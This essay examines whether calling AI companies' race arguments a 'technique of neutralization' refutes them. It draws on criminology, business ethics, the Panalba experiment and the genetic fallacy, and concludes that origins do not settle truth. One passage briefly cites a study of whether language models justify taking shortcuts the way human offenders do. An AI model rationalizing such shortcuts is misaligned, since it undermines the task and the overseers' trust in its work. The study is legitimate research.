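# Does calling a justification a "technique of neutralization" refute it? The case of AI race arguments

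## What a technique of neutralization is, and how the label came to be applied to the AI race

A technique of neutralization is a justification or excuse that lets someone break a norm they still accept without feeling guilty or being blamed by others. The sociologists Sykes and Matza introduced the term in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957) to explain juvenile delinquency. Later researchers looked for such techniques among car thieves, soldiers, file sharers and shoppers who don't buy fair trade products.

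Some leaders of AI companies now say that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. They justify building it anyway by arguing that rivals will build it regardless and that the outcome would be worse if those rivals led. To their critics, this race argument sounds like another technique of neutralization. Whether that label weakens the argument depends partly on what the criminologists were claiming. They described what such justifications do for people and left open whether the justifications are true.

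### The theory of 1957

A leading account of delinquency in the 1950s held that delinquents live in a subculture whose values invert those of respectable society. Sykes and Matza, who took this account from the sociologist Albert Cohen, had four objections. First, many delinquents seem ashamed, but a boy who really thought stealing was right would be indignant at being arrested. Second, many delinquents admire honest people. Third, they have rules about who may be a victim ("don't steal from friends"), which would be odd if they thought theft was a virtue. Fourth, they grow up dependent on adults who mostly condemn crime, including adults who commit it. Sykes and Matza admitted that some of this evidence was thin, since much of it came from clinicians and from the impressions of people who worked with young offenders.

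Delinquents who mostly accept the rules can still break them by stretching the exceptions. Almost everyone condemns killing, but soldiers may kill an enemy in combat until they capture him. Criminal law also has exceptions, including self-defense, necessity, insanity and compulsion. Sykes and Matza argue that much delinquency rests on "an unrecognized extension of defenses to crimes", meaning justifications that the delinquent finds valid but courts and society at large do not.

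Sykes and Matza argued that rationalizations can come before an act and make it possible, as well as soothe the conscience afterward, which is how people usually think of them. For example, a boy answers the objection to stealing in advance, steals a car, and goes on believing that stealing is wrong.

They described five techniques. Denial of responsibility means blaming the act on outside forces, such as bad companions or a slum neighborhood. Denial of injury means admitting the act but disputing the harm, as when a car thief says he was only borrowing the car. Denial of the victim means admitting the harm but claiming it was deserved, as when a boy who vandalizes a school says he was paying back an unfair teacher. Condemnation of the condemners means changing the subject to the accusers, as when a delinquent facing the police talks about police corruption. Appeal to higher loyalties means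 citing a duty to a smaller group that conflicts with the law, such as the duty never to squeal on a friend.

Any of these justifications can be true. A delinquent who blames the slum is repeating what many sociologists said about delinquency. Sykes and Matza remarked on the similarity before adding, "It is not the validity of this orientation that concerns us here". They were concerned with its function of deflecting blame. Similarly, a delinquent who condemns the condemners may be right that some police are corrupt, but the validity of this "jaundiced viewpoint" mattered less to Sykes and Matza than its use in turning criticism aside. They even noted that society sometimes agrees with the delinquent's denial of injury, for instance about truancy and pranks.

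They also offered the causal part of the theory as a hypothesis and called the existing research "scattered and fragmentary". According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of studies and found that neutralizations are common among offenders, but that their role in causing offenses is still debated. So even in criminology, where the theory began, identifying a neutralization does not establish that it caused the act.

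### The inventory and its race-like entries

The list of techniques grew as researchers applied the theory beyond delinquency. The philosopher Joseph Heath, for example, applied it to business ethics. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2019) tried to organize the list. They searched the literature of criminology, psychology, business ethics and management for quoted examples, merged similar ones, and sorted the remaining 1,251 into four categories: distorting the facts, negating the norm, blaming the circumstances and hiding behind oneself.

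Several entries could be remarks about AI. Under negating the norm, among comparisons with worse offenders, Kaptein and van Helvoort list the claim that if the speaker does not do it, someone else will "and in a worse way". They put "Why should I be the first?", nicknamed the pioneer's lament, under blaming the circumstances, as a complaint that one person's good conduct is useless unless others join in. That category also includes "I just didn't have any other choice" and the example of a consumer who picks the lesser evil from five equally bad products.

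The race argument also partly resembles the appeal to higher loyalties, though it fits the 1957 version poorly. Sykes and Matza had in mind people who put a gang or a friend above society. A developer who speaks of protecting humanity, or the democracies, claims loyalty to a group at least as large as the one whose norm is at stake. The broader inventory can accommodate this claim under appeals to higher goals, such as "It's for the greater good".

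A match with Kaptein and van Helvoort's inventory doesn't prove much, because they included only statements that people had used to justify or excuse deviant behavior. In every case, someone had already judged the conduct wrong. A new statement in the same words may come from someone whose conduct is not wrong at all. Kaptein and van Helvoort tested the model by asking nine academics and practitioners to sort 30 randomly chosen examples into its 60 finest divisions, and the panel agreed with the original placing 85 percent of the time. That is decent evidence that people can recognize the kinds, but it has no bearing on whether a given speaker is mistaken. One kind, the false dilemma, does require a mistake by definition, because the speaker claims to face conflicting options "when actually there are more alternatives available". Classifying a developer's statement as a false dilemma therefore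 requires finding another alternative first.

### From offenders to AI developers

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, called this kind of justification an excuse before most critics did. In a 2023 interview with the New York Times, he spoke of regret over his life's work and said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk gave a similar reason in June 2025 for having started an AI company after years of warnings about the technology: "it's happening whether I do it or not".

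Musk's words appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement contains the neutralization charge without the criminologists' term. When worried parents ask AI researchers why they do this work, the researchers reply that otherwise China will do it first, which would be worse. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody said so when OpenAI began, and that people who believed it would at least raise the idea of a treaty. They suggest, as a guess, that the reply appeals because it might justify the work, whether or not it is anyone's actual motive.

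Two academic papers address related questions. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article in *AI and Society*, compares what AI developers say about their responsibilities with the philosophical literature on "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that each can disclaim responsibility for it. It is about moral agency in ordinary development work, not the race in particular. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* does use the criminologists' categories, but applies them to language models, examining whether the models' justifications for taking a shortcut match the ones human offenders give.

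The label suits the race argument well in one respect. Sykes and Matza's delinquent has something to neutralize only because he believes in the rule he breaks, and several AI leaders plainly believe that their work is dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Sam Altman, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent.

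The label fits the race argument badly in another respect. Nobody disputed that stealing cars was against the rules, but much of the dispute over advanced AI is about whether building it breaks a norm when others are building it too. A critic who calls the race argument a neutralization has already assumed that it does.

### The race argument in full

People tend to give the argument in fragments. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes it in three claims: they will build it if we don't, that would be worse, and we would like to stop but can't. A version worth testing needs four premises. In them, "we" means the developer speaking, and "it" means AI that could do grave and widespread harm.

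1. Others will build it soon whatever we do.
2. The outcome is worse if they lead.
3. Our taking part improves the outcome, even after counting the speed and pressure we add.
4. No less dangerous course would do as well.

So taking part is justified, or at least excused.

Musk's remark supplies only premise 1. He went on to say that he would rather be a participant than a spectator, which is a preference. Premise 3 doesn't follow from the first two premises, but it seems to, so speakers skip it most easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 30 percent if a reckless rival leads and 20 percent if a careful company leads. The careful company enters and has an even chance of winning. If its entry changed nothing else, the risk would fall to 25 percent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds five points to the risk whoever wins, the risk is back at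 30 percent. The company's entry has then not reduced the risk, even though rivals were going to build the technology anyway and were more dangerous. In this simple model, taking part helps only if the company's chance of displacing the rival, multiplied by the difference in risk between them, is greater than the risk its entry adds.

Premise 4 is also a separate claim. Even if racing is better than staying out altogether, a company might have a better option, such as following some way behind the leaders or doing safety research without training the most powerful models.

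Amodei (2026) makes most of the argument in a recent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. For premise 1, the essay describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". A later passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind them. For premise 2, the essay says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had written that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

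On premise 3, Amodei says that a company run the way Anthropic intends to be run could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. It would do this by example, as other firms copy its safety methods and compete for recruits who care about them. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". On premise 4, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for a slower pace and for legislation to enforce it.

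The essay's case for building AI goes beyond the race argument. Amodei expressly denies that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also gives reasons for building AI that don't depend on rivals, chiefly its benefits to medicine and science. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition bears on premise 3, because having a careful developer in the lead would improve little if care made no difference.

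### Justification and excuse

The conclusion of the argument has two versions, "justified" and "at least excused". Someone who justifies an act claims it was right, while someone who excuses it admits it was wrong but denies or reduces the blame. A driver is justified in speeding to get a bleeding passenger to the hospital, but only excused if he speeds because a hijacker is holding a gun. Sykes and Matza called all their techniques justifications, though denial of responsibility is an excuse in these terms. Kaptein and van Helvoort separate the two. Their first two categories cover ways of denying that the behavior was deviant, and the other two cover ways of denying responsibility for it.

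The race argument can be offered as a justification or as an excuse. Together, premises 1 to 4 claim that building is the best available course, which would be a justification. "We have no choice" is an excuse, which makes the weaker claim that developers should not be blamed even if building is wrong. Outsiders have little reason to prevent building if it is right, but if it is wrong and merely excusable, a government has every reason to prevent it, even while treating the people involved leniently.

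Kaptein and van Helvoort point out that it is safer to deny wrongdoing first, because someone who fails at that can still deny responsibility. A developer who loses the argument over premise 3 can still answer that the competition left no choice. The listener should notice that this is a weaker claim, since the developer is no longer defending the conduct as right and is only denying blame for it.

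Current statements from the industry are often hard to classify. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. This could be an excuse, but it could equally come from people who think it is right for them to take part as long as others keep racing, and who would still prefer everyone to slow down.

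### Function, sincerity and soundness

Calling an argument a neutralization describes its function for the speaker, such as quieting guilt or deflecting criticism. Readers can easily take the label as also judging whether the speaker believes the argument, or whether it is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Sykes and Matza were writing about function. They assumed that delinquents generally find their own justifications valid, so the label was never an accusation of lying.

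Observers of the AI companies disagree about whether executives believe what they say about the race. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that the reply about China may have come after the decision to build. The AI researcher David Krueger, in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (reproduced on openparliament.ca), said that the chief executives' fears are real, and that they are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally do not believe that anything can. Even if Krueger is right, the executives could still be wrong about the race, as sincere people often are about things that suit them.

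Hinton's case shows that the three questions are separate. He said himself that the thought consoled him, so its function is clear. He also seems to believe it. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he estimated that without him AI would have arrived "a week or two" later, and added, "So I don't feel that guilty". He applies the same reasoning to praise, insisting that many researchers built the field over decades and that the press is wrong to credit one person, which someone only looking for an excuse would not usually do.

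Historians of computing could judge whether he is correct about the week or two, but his relief and candor don't help to settle it. If he is correct, he has a version of premise 1 for his own career, though he would need more than that to show that the work was right. He also expected AI to do mostly good when he began, and Zhao reports him saying that with the same knowledge he would make the same choices again. On that account, he was not breaking any norm he accepted at the time, and the "normal excuse" of 2023 came decades too late to have neutralized anything in advance. The companies now training new models, by contrast, are giving their reasons before they act.

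## The case that the label discredits the argument

On one view, showing that the race argument is a technique of neutralization is enough reason to reject it. People don't feel obliged to debate a car thief who says the owner was probably insured, because they recognize the excuse. Research on business best supports this view, because the people making excuses there are respectable, educated and often sincere.

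### Excuses in firms

Joseph Heath, the philosopher who applied neutralization theory to business ethics, argued in 2008 that people who do wrong in firms seldom disagree with everyone else about right and wrong. An executive who hides a safety defect knows that doing so is wrong. Heath thinks ordinary people with ordinary values do wrong at work because firms and markets keep supplying them with plausible excuses, whereas popular explanations blame bad character or warped values.

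Competition supplies two of these. Suppose a paint manufacturer could save money by dumping solvent in a river, as its rivals already do. If it pays for proper disposal, its paint will cost more and its customers will leave. The manager concludes that he has no choice, which is Sykes and Matza's denial of responsibility with the market blamed instead of the slum. He also concludes that someone else will do it anyway, because the customers who leave will buy from a rival that dumps the same solvent, and the river will be no cleaner.

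Both excuses start from the fact that firms lose business to less scrupulous rivals. If the manager goes wrong, it is probably by ignoring other options, such as accepting a smaller profit, reporting his rivals, or lobbying for a rule that binds everyone. Managers who say they have "no choice" often mean that every alternative would reduce profits. Heath grants that competitive pressure is sometimes a valid excuse, so the theory doesn't imply that every manager who offers it is mistaken.

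Heath argues that excuses of this kind also need sympathetic peers to survive, and a firm provides plenty of them. A manager who tells his colleagues that everyone dumps solvent will probably persuade them, because they could lose the same customers and feel guilty about the same thing. He would have more trouble persuading the people who live downstream.

Telling managers that dumping is wrong achieves little if they already believe it, so Heath proposes teaching people to recognize the common excuses and treat them as suspect. Someone who has learned that people often say "someone else will do it" before doing wrong may notice when he starts saying it himself.

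A critic of the AI companies can use most of this. The companies compete fiercely, their employees spend their days among people in the same position, and "someone else will do it" is close to premise 1 of the race argument. The point about audiences fits less well, because AI executives make the race argument in newspapers and before Congress, where some listeners would like to shut the companies down, and many legislators accept it. If only sympathetic audiences accepted such excuses, the argument should have done worse there. The critic could reply that legislators who want to beat China are also sympathetic, but that comes close to defining a sympathetic audience as one that is persuaded.

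### The Panalba boards

Heath cites a role-playing experiment to show how much depends on the excuses available. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) asked groups of management students and executives to act as the board of Upjohn, which sold a profitable drug called Panalba. The drug's side effects included death. Competitors sold equally effective substitutes at the same price, with almost none of the side effects. The board could recall the drug at once, choose one of several half measures, or use legal and political pressure to stop the government from banning it.

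The case was based on a real one, in which Upjohn fought the ban until it had to withdraw Panalba from the American market in 1970. Armstrong invented the accounting figures to make the choice stark. Compared with a recall, fighting the ban would save stockholders 16 million dollars and cost customers 33.8 million dollars in uncompensated deaths and illnesses.

Armstrong and 32 others ran the exercise 91 times between 1972 and 1977, with groups from 10 countries. Heath reports that in the ordinary version, 79 percent of the boards chose to fight the ban, the most irresponsible option. The figure fell to 22 percent when the boards were told that they had a duty to all stakeholders, including customers and employees as well as stockholders. Armstrong also described the case on paper to 71 faculty members, managers and students. Of these, 97 percent called Upjohn's conduct irresponsible and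 2 percent said they would have done the same.

The full results are a little more complicated.

| Version of the exercise | Groups | Fought the ban | Recalled the drug at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement of the board's duty | 57 | 79% | 0% |
| Duty to stockholders | 41 | 76% | 0% |
| Duty to all stakeholders, with figures on harm to each group | 57 | 23% | 12% |
| Stakeholder representatives on the board, with the same figures | 59 | 22% | 29% |

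Telling the boards that they served the stockholders made almost no difference, which suggests that the players already assumed it. The boards that behaved better had received both a wider duty and a table showing what each option would cost customers and employees. Neither worked by itself. When Armstrong supplied the table without the wider duty, the boards did slightly worse than before, though the difference could have been chance. So Heath's summary overstates a little how much the description of the duty mattered.

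Armstrong noticed players making excuses, though he didn't measure them. Many players seemed troubled by what they had decided. Some misread the evidence in a way that made the drug look less harmful. Others said they were merely following their role. Armstrong doubted this, because many players' decisions were hard to change when he gave them the stakeholder role. In a survey of some players before the exercise, 76 percent said that as managers they would look after all the stakeholders.

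The experiment supports Heath on the main point. People who would condemn an act as outsiders may commit it when their position gives them a way to see it as acceptable, and fewer commit it when their position no longer does. This was a role-play, and nobody's job or health depended on the outcome. Three of the ordinary board's seven members also favored the drug from the start. But the boards in the third row of the table had the same members with the same leanings, and most of those boards still declined to fight the ban.

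The experiment does almost nothing to show whether such excuses are true, because Armstrong designed the case so that they would fail. A recall had the lowest total cost by his figures. "If we don't sell it, someone else will" would have been useless to the Upjohn board, since the competition was selling a safer drug. To resemble the AI race, the case would need a rival with a deadlier drug, ready to take over Upjohn's customers if Upjohn withdrew. The board would then have to ask how much deadlier the other drug was, and how many customers Upjohn would keep away from it by staying in the market. Players who gave the same excuse in that version could be right.

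### The charge against AI companies

Several critics say something similar about AI companies without using the criminologists' term. They focus mostly on how companies use the race argument to resist regulation, and less on whether they should build the technology at all.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, told a reporter that the idea of a great contest between nations is "simply a cover" for companies to gather more power and funding. In another interview, excerpted in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, she said that the industry's supporters use the arms race to "avert safety and security scrutiny" of military AI, while promising technologies whose value for defense is unsubstantiated. The word "cover" suggests that the companies are hiding a motive, an accusation Sykes and Matza did not make against the delinquents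 they described.

The AI Now Institute has documented several cases of people citing China or national security to argue against regulation. Its *US-China AI Race* describes Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which an Associated Press photographer captured. They included a response to proposals to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former senior defense officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China as a reason to worry about a federal privacy bill.

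This is good evidence that the companies and their allies find the argument useful, and some evidence that they would use it regardless of its merits, since they gave the same reason for opposing quite different proposals. But antitrust and privacy bills have little to do with whether a careful developer should build dangerous AI before a careless one does, and a lobbyist who misuses an argument in one dispute may still have a point in another.

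The institute also disputes some of the facts. The lobbyists' argument assumed that China leaves its own technology companies alone, but the Chinese government had toughened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and passed a growing number of data protection laws. This objection would be just as strong if the lobbyists had been sincere.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri makes the most sustained case that the reasoning is false. He attacks the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has won the race. Part of the evidence is how companies use this belief. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked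 for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

Abiri makes the case by testing three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice, rather than relying on these quotations. The assumptions are that a lead gained by deregulating would last, that safety rules would slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first would make a country safer overall, even after counting the dangers of haste. He rejects all three. Against the first, for example, he cites a popular chatbot ranking on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

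He only then asks why the belief persists. He answers that it suits technology companies and politicians, but concedes that this can't fully explain it, since many policymakers who hold the belief genuinely want security. He suggests that they may also have a zero-sum bias, a tendency to see a situation as more competitive than it is.

The case for deregulation fails if Abiri is right about the three assumptions, even if every executive who makes it is honest. If he is wrong about them, pointing out that the companies profit doesn't help his objection. Abiri says the most of any of the critics about whether the argument is true, and he relies the least on motive. His target is also narrower than the race argument. A person can accept premises 1 to 4 and still want governments to regulate every developer, and Amodei asks for legislation while defending Anthropic's decision to build. Abiri's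 evidence that leads are short even gives premise 1 some support, because it shows how quickly others catch up.

Two papers from 2026 examine how competition affects behavior inside AI companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes its main idea from a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Before the accident, engineers had seen hot gas wear away the seals on the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies are under similar pressure. They think rivalry encourages companies to treat safety work as an obstacle, and that companies take each release that passes without disaster as evidence that the next will be safe.

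This looks much like neutralization from outside, but the psychology is different. The delinquents Sykes and Matza describe know they are breaking a rule and have an excuse ready. The managers who approved the Challenger launch no longer saw themselves as breaking a rule and believed the launch was safe, so they didn't need an excuse. Barkett and colleagues insist that the process requires no villains. They don't say that the race argument is false, and they worry about the competition because they treat it as real.

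They also acknowledge that their evidence is inconclusive. Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies, and the companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could happen in organizations that were learning from experience. "Consistency is not proof," they write. They propose comparing the dates of policy changes with outside events. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while changes that follow a competitor's moves would suggest that standards are slipping.

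In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses public documents to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All four had published principles and set up ethics review bodies, but Frimpong concludes that the reviewers often lacked the power to change or delay a product when competition was intense. The evidence includes Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the departure of prominent safety researchers from OpenAI. Conflict at Microsoft was less visible. Frimpong finds no company that openly rejected ethics, and does not claim to know what the companies intended.

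This evidence is weaker than a comparison of four companies might suggest. One person read and classified all the documents. Frimpong also picked companies that had already had public disputes over ethics and that faced strong competition, so the study can't show that competition caused the disputes. A fair test would need to include some companies that faced less competition.

If these two papers are right, a company that joins the race because it is more careful than its rivals may become less careful by racing. That would be a reason to doubt premise 3 of the race argument, and even an executive with honest motives would have to answer it.

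### From useful to dismissible

Khlaaf's remark about a cover is the only one of these criticisms that goes straight from the race argument's usefulness to its dismissal. The most charitable version of the missing steps is roughly as follows. AI companies gain a great deal if people accept the argument, and people in competitive businesses regularly use excuses of the same form when they want to continue doing something harmful. The companies would therefore very probably make the argument whether or not it was true. Their making it is then almost no evidence that it is true, so the listener may set it aside.

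People regularly discount a claim, often sensibly, because the speaker would make it whether or not it were true. A customer who ignores a salesman's warning that the offer ends tonight rarely regrets it. Legislators have a further reason to dismiss AI companies' race argument without refuting it. The companies can afford to produce a new version for every bill, and if legislators had to refute each one before acting, they might never act.

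How well this works for AI depends partly on how often excuses of this form are false. If they nearly always are, ignoring them is a good policy even if it is occasionally a mistake. But neither body of research can be used to estimate that rate, because Kaptein and van Helvoort's inventory includes only defenses of deviant conduct, and Armstrong wrote a case in which the right answer was clear from the start.

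Whether the label should discredit an argument also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Heath's proposal to flag excuses is easiest to accept when people apply it to their own reasoning. A manager who wrongly distrusts his own excuse will usually lose some money, but a government that wrongly ignores the race argument could, if premise 2 is true, leave the most dangerous technology to the worst developer. Heath wanted people only to treat such reasoning as suspect, which is a reason to check it but not to ignore it.

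The last step is the hardest to justify. Even if a company's word is no evidence for the argument, critics may set the argument aside only if nothing else supports it. That is often true of a salesman's claim about when an offer ends, because the customer has no other way to check. But people outside the companies can investigate the race argument's claims about how close rivals are, how they would behave if they led, and how one more competitor affects the pace. A critic who dismisses the argument without investigating these claims must hold that its origin in self-interest counts against its truth, an inference that philosophers usually call the genetic fallacy.

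## The objection that origins do not settle truth

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false merely by its origin. A critic who rejects the race argument because it comforts the people who make it seems to commit this fallacy. Premises 1 to 4 are about rivals, risks and alternatives, not about whether executives find the argument comforting.

### From Cohen and Nagel to Bulverism

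Philosophers usually credit the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who used it in a 1934 logic textbook. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, quotes them describing two mistakes. One is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as when a theorist works out how the earliest humans "must have" invented language or government. The other is to suppose that the history of a science, an art or an institution "can take the place of a logical analysis of its structure". Neither mistake has much to do with excuses, but Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that the meaning later widened to cover attempts to judge any belief by its causes, though textbooks still disagree about whether praising a belief for its source counts.

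In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the "context of discovery", meaning how someone came to think of a theory, and the "context of justification", meaning the case for accepting it. The Nazis had been condemning theories, including his, as Jewish in origin, and he had lost his post in Berlin in 1933. Srinivasan reports that Reichenbach seems to have drawn the distinction to answer them.

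Even in science, ideas commonly have disreputable origins. *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry on the logic reference site Fallacy Files, cites the chemist Kekulé, who claimed to have discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists had to test the idea, and the dream counted neither for it nor against it. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control because she would otherwise lose the election, which doesn't make the position wrong. Admirable origins don't settle whether a position is right either. If the politician's position cost her donations instead, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make the position right. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company and gives up a fortune also shows courage, but this by itself is no evidence that the race argument is false.

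C. S. Lewis's essay "Bulverism", written in the 1940s and reproduced on the website Fish Eaters, criticizes the habit of explaining why opponents hold a view instead of answering it. He complained that a Freudian would attribute a hundred people's admiration for Elizabeth I to their mother complexes, and that a Marxist would say they valued freedom because they belonged to the bourgeoisie and profited from it. Lewis named the habit after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concluded that he would never need to refute anyone.

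Lewis allowed critics to explain the psychology behind someone's error, but only after they had shown that it was an error. Gilad Abiri's critique of deregulation follows this order. Heidy Khlaaf's remark about a "cover" is Bulverism if it stands alone, although her institute also disputes some of the companies' factual claims.

### Where the inference breaks

Erol, in *Genetic Fallacy and Its Application to an Anti-Immigrant Argument*, writes out a simple example. Luna thinks eating meat is unethical. She has a pet cow, so she is biased and her judgment is clouded. Therefore she is mistaken, and there is nothing unethical about eating meat. Everything before the last sentence could be true, but the last sentence doesn't follow. The quick case against the race argument has the same shape:

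(a) The race argument relieves the guilt of people who build dangerous AI.

(b) Arguments that relieve guilt are techniques of neutralization.

(c) Therefore the race argument is false.

Lines (a) and (b) show at most that the race argument is a neutralization. The critic can reach (c) only by adding the premise that neutralizations are always or nearly always false, which Sykes and Matza never claimed. Line (b) is also too broad. A doctor who tells parents they could not have prevented their child's illness relieves their guilt, and is usually telling the truth. Line (c) is loosely worded, because the race argument could have a false premise and a company might still be right to build AI for another reason, such as the medical benefits Dario Amodei cites.

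Suppose a driver crashes through a farmer's fence and explains that a truck swerved into her lane and forced her off the road. Her story saves her the cost of the fence, protects her license and eases her conscience. It has the form of a denial of responsibility, and a driver who had dozed off might say the same thing. But her dashboard camera recorded the truck swerving. The farmer could not have found this out by studying her motives, because they would have been the same if she had fallen asleep.

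Klement explains why it is difficult to repair the inference by arguing that self-serving beliefs are usually false. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable, but its answers aren't usually wrong. A critic can infer that a belief is probably false from the process that produced it only if that process is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces many more false beliefs than true ones. Believing the opposite of whatever experts say would be anti-reliable, but Klement sees little reason to think that wishful thinking is.

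If a company would make the argument whether or not it was true, hearing the company make it should not change how much the listener believes it, which might not be much. The argument needs all four premises, and if each had a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 percent. But this doubt comes from how much the argument claims, and it would be just as great if the people making the argument had nothing to gain.

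Some philosophers defend more careful kinds of reasoning from origins. But even *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) agrees that the Nazis' support for smoking bans is no argument against such bans, given the independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

### Argument and testimony

If the driver had no camera, the farmer has only her word, and it matters that she would gain by lying. Fallacy Files distinguishes testimony from argument in this way. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar can still give a sound argument, because other people can check the premises and see whether the conclusion follows. The philosopher David Hitchcock similarly notes in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* that someone who doubts a statement made on a person's say-so is responding to a statement, not an argument. According to Fallacy Files, it is therefore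 not a fallacy to point out that a witness stands to gain, but it is one to treat "that's what you'd expect them to say" as an answer to an argument.

Anyone can check the race argument's reasoning, but its premises are harder to assess because the evidence for each is partly public and partly private.

| Premise | What outsiders can check | What may rest on a company's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Others will build it soon whatever we do | How released models compare, and how quickly rivals catch up | What the company has learned about rivals' unreleased work |
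| 2. The outcome is worse if they lead | Rivals' past conduct, their published safety policies and the laws that bind them | What rivals have said or done in private dealings |
| 3. Our taking part improves the outcome | Whether other firms copy the company's safety methods, and whether they speed up after its releases | How often safety concerns have delayed a product, and how often competition has shortened a test |
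| 4. No less dangerous course would do as well | Proposals for pauses and treaties, and the results of safety research done elsewhere | Whether the company could afford to follow behind, and which research needs its most powerful models |

Premise 1 is the most open to public checking. Abiri's readers, for example, could look up the chatbot ranking he cited without trusting any company's account of the race. Premise 2 is mostly a forecast. Nobody has inside knowledge of what a rival would do with a lead it doesn't yet have, so a company that makes very confident claims about this should be able to give its reasons.

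Premise 3 depends most on private knowledge, because it concerns the speaker's own effect on the world. Outsiders can do the calculations in the simple model given earlier, but they can't easily find out how careful the company is. The company knows more about this than anyone else and has the most to lose by admitting that its standards have slipped.

An example from Lewis applies here, though it also shows a limit to his rule. He imagines doing his accounts and concluding that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can't find out whether he is right by examining his psychology, and must check the figures. If the arithmetic is correct, his hopes are irrelevant. This works because Lewis lets the other person see the figures. A company that withholds its figures asks the public to trust its total, and the public may reasonably ask what the company gains from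 being believed. The company can end that discussion by publishing the figures or letting outsiders inspect them. If it refuses, premise 3 may lack support but could still be true.

### The symmetry problem

Lewis called Bulverism "a truly democratic game" because everyone can play it. People told him that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. He answered that modern people have every reason to convince themselves that nobody will judge them after death. He thought both remarks might be true, but that neither had any bearing on whether Christianity is true.

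The AI debate offers the same opportunities. A company that has fallen behind would gain from a pause that held back its leading competitors. Regulators would gain staff and powers from new laws. Campaigning groups need donations, which are easier to raise from frightened people. Authors who predict disaster sell books, and someone who has warned of catastrophe for 20 years might find it painful to conclude that careful companies had the problem under control.

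If these interests refuted what people said, they would refute every side's position, and so both a claim and its denial. But a company either is justified in building dangerous AI under present conditions or it isn't, so one side must be right about that, however much it has to gain.

The criminologists' categories can be applied just as easily to advocates of a pause. Suppose someone tells one of them that people will die of diseases that AI could have cured. The advocate might reply that the cures were not coming soon, which resembles denial of injury. He might blame the companies for leaving no other option, which resembles denial of responsibility, or say that the survival of humanity comes first, which resembles an appeal to higher loyalties. All of these replies could be correct. Meanwhile, an executive who dismisses the advocate as an attention-seeker is using another of the techniques,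 condemning the condemners.

Philosophers who argue from origins have a similar difficulty. Srinivasan considers a critic who says that people's moral beliefs aren't knowledge, because a different upbringing could easily have given them different and false ones. The critic relies on the principle that a belief counts as knowledge only if the method behind it could not easily have led to a false belief. But people also get their theories of knowledge from their upbringing and education. Srinivasan remarks that one is much more likely to accept this principle after studying philosophy at Oxford in recent years. The critic's conclusion might still be true, but the critic can give other people little reason to believe it.

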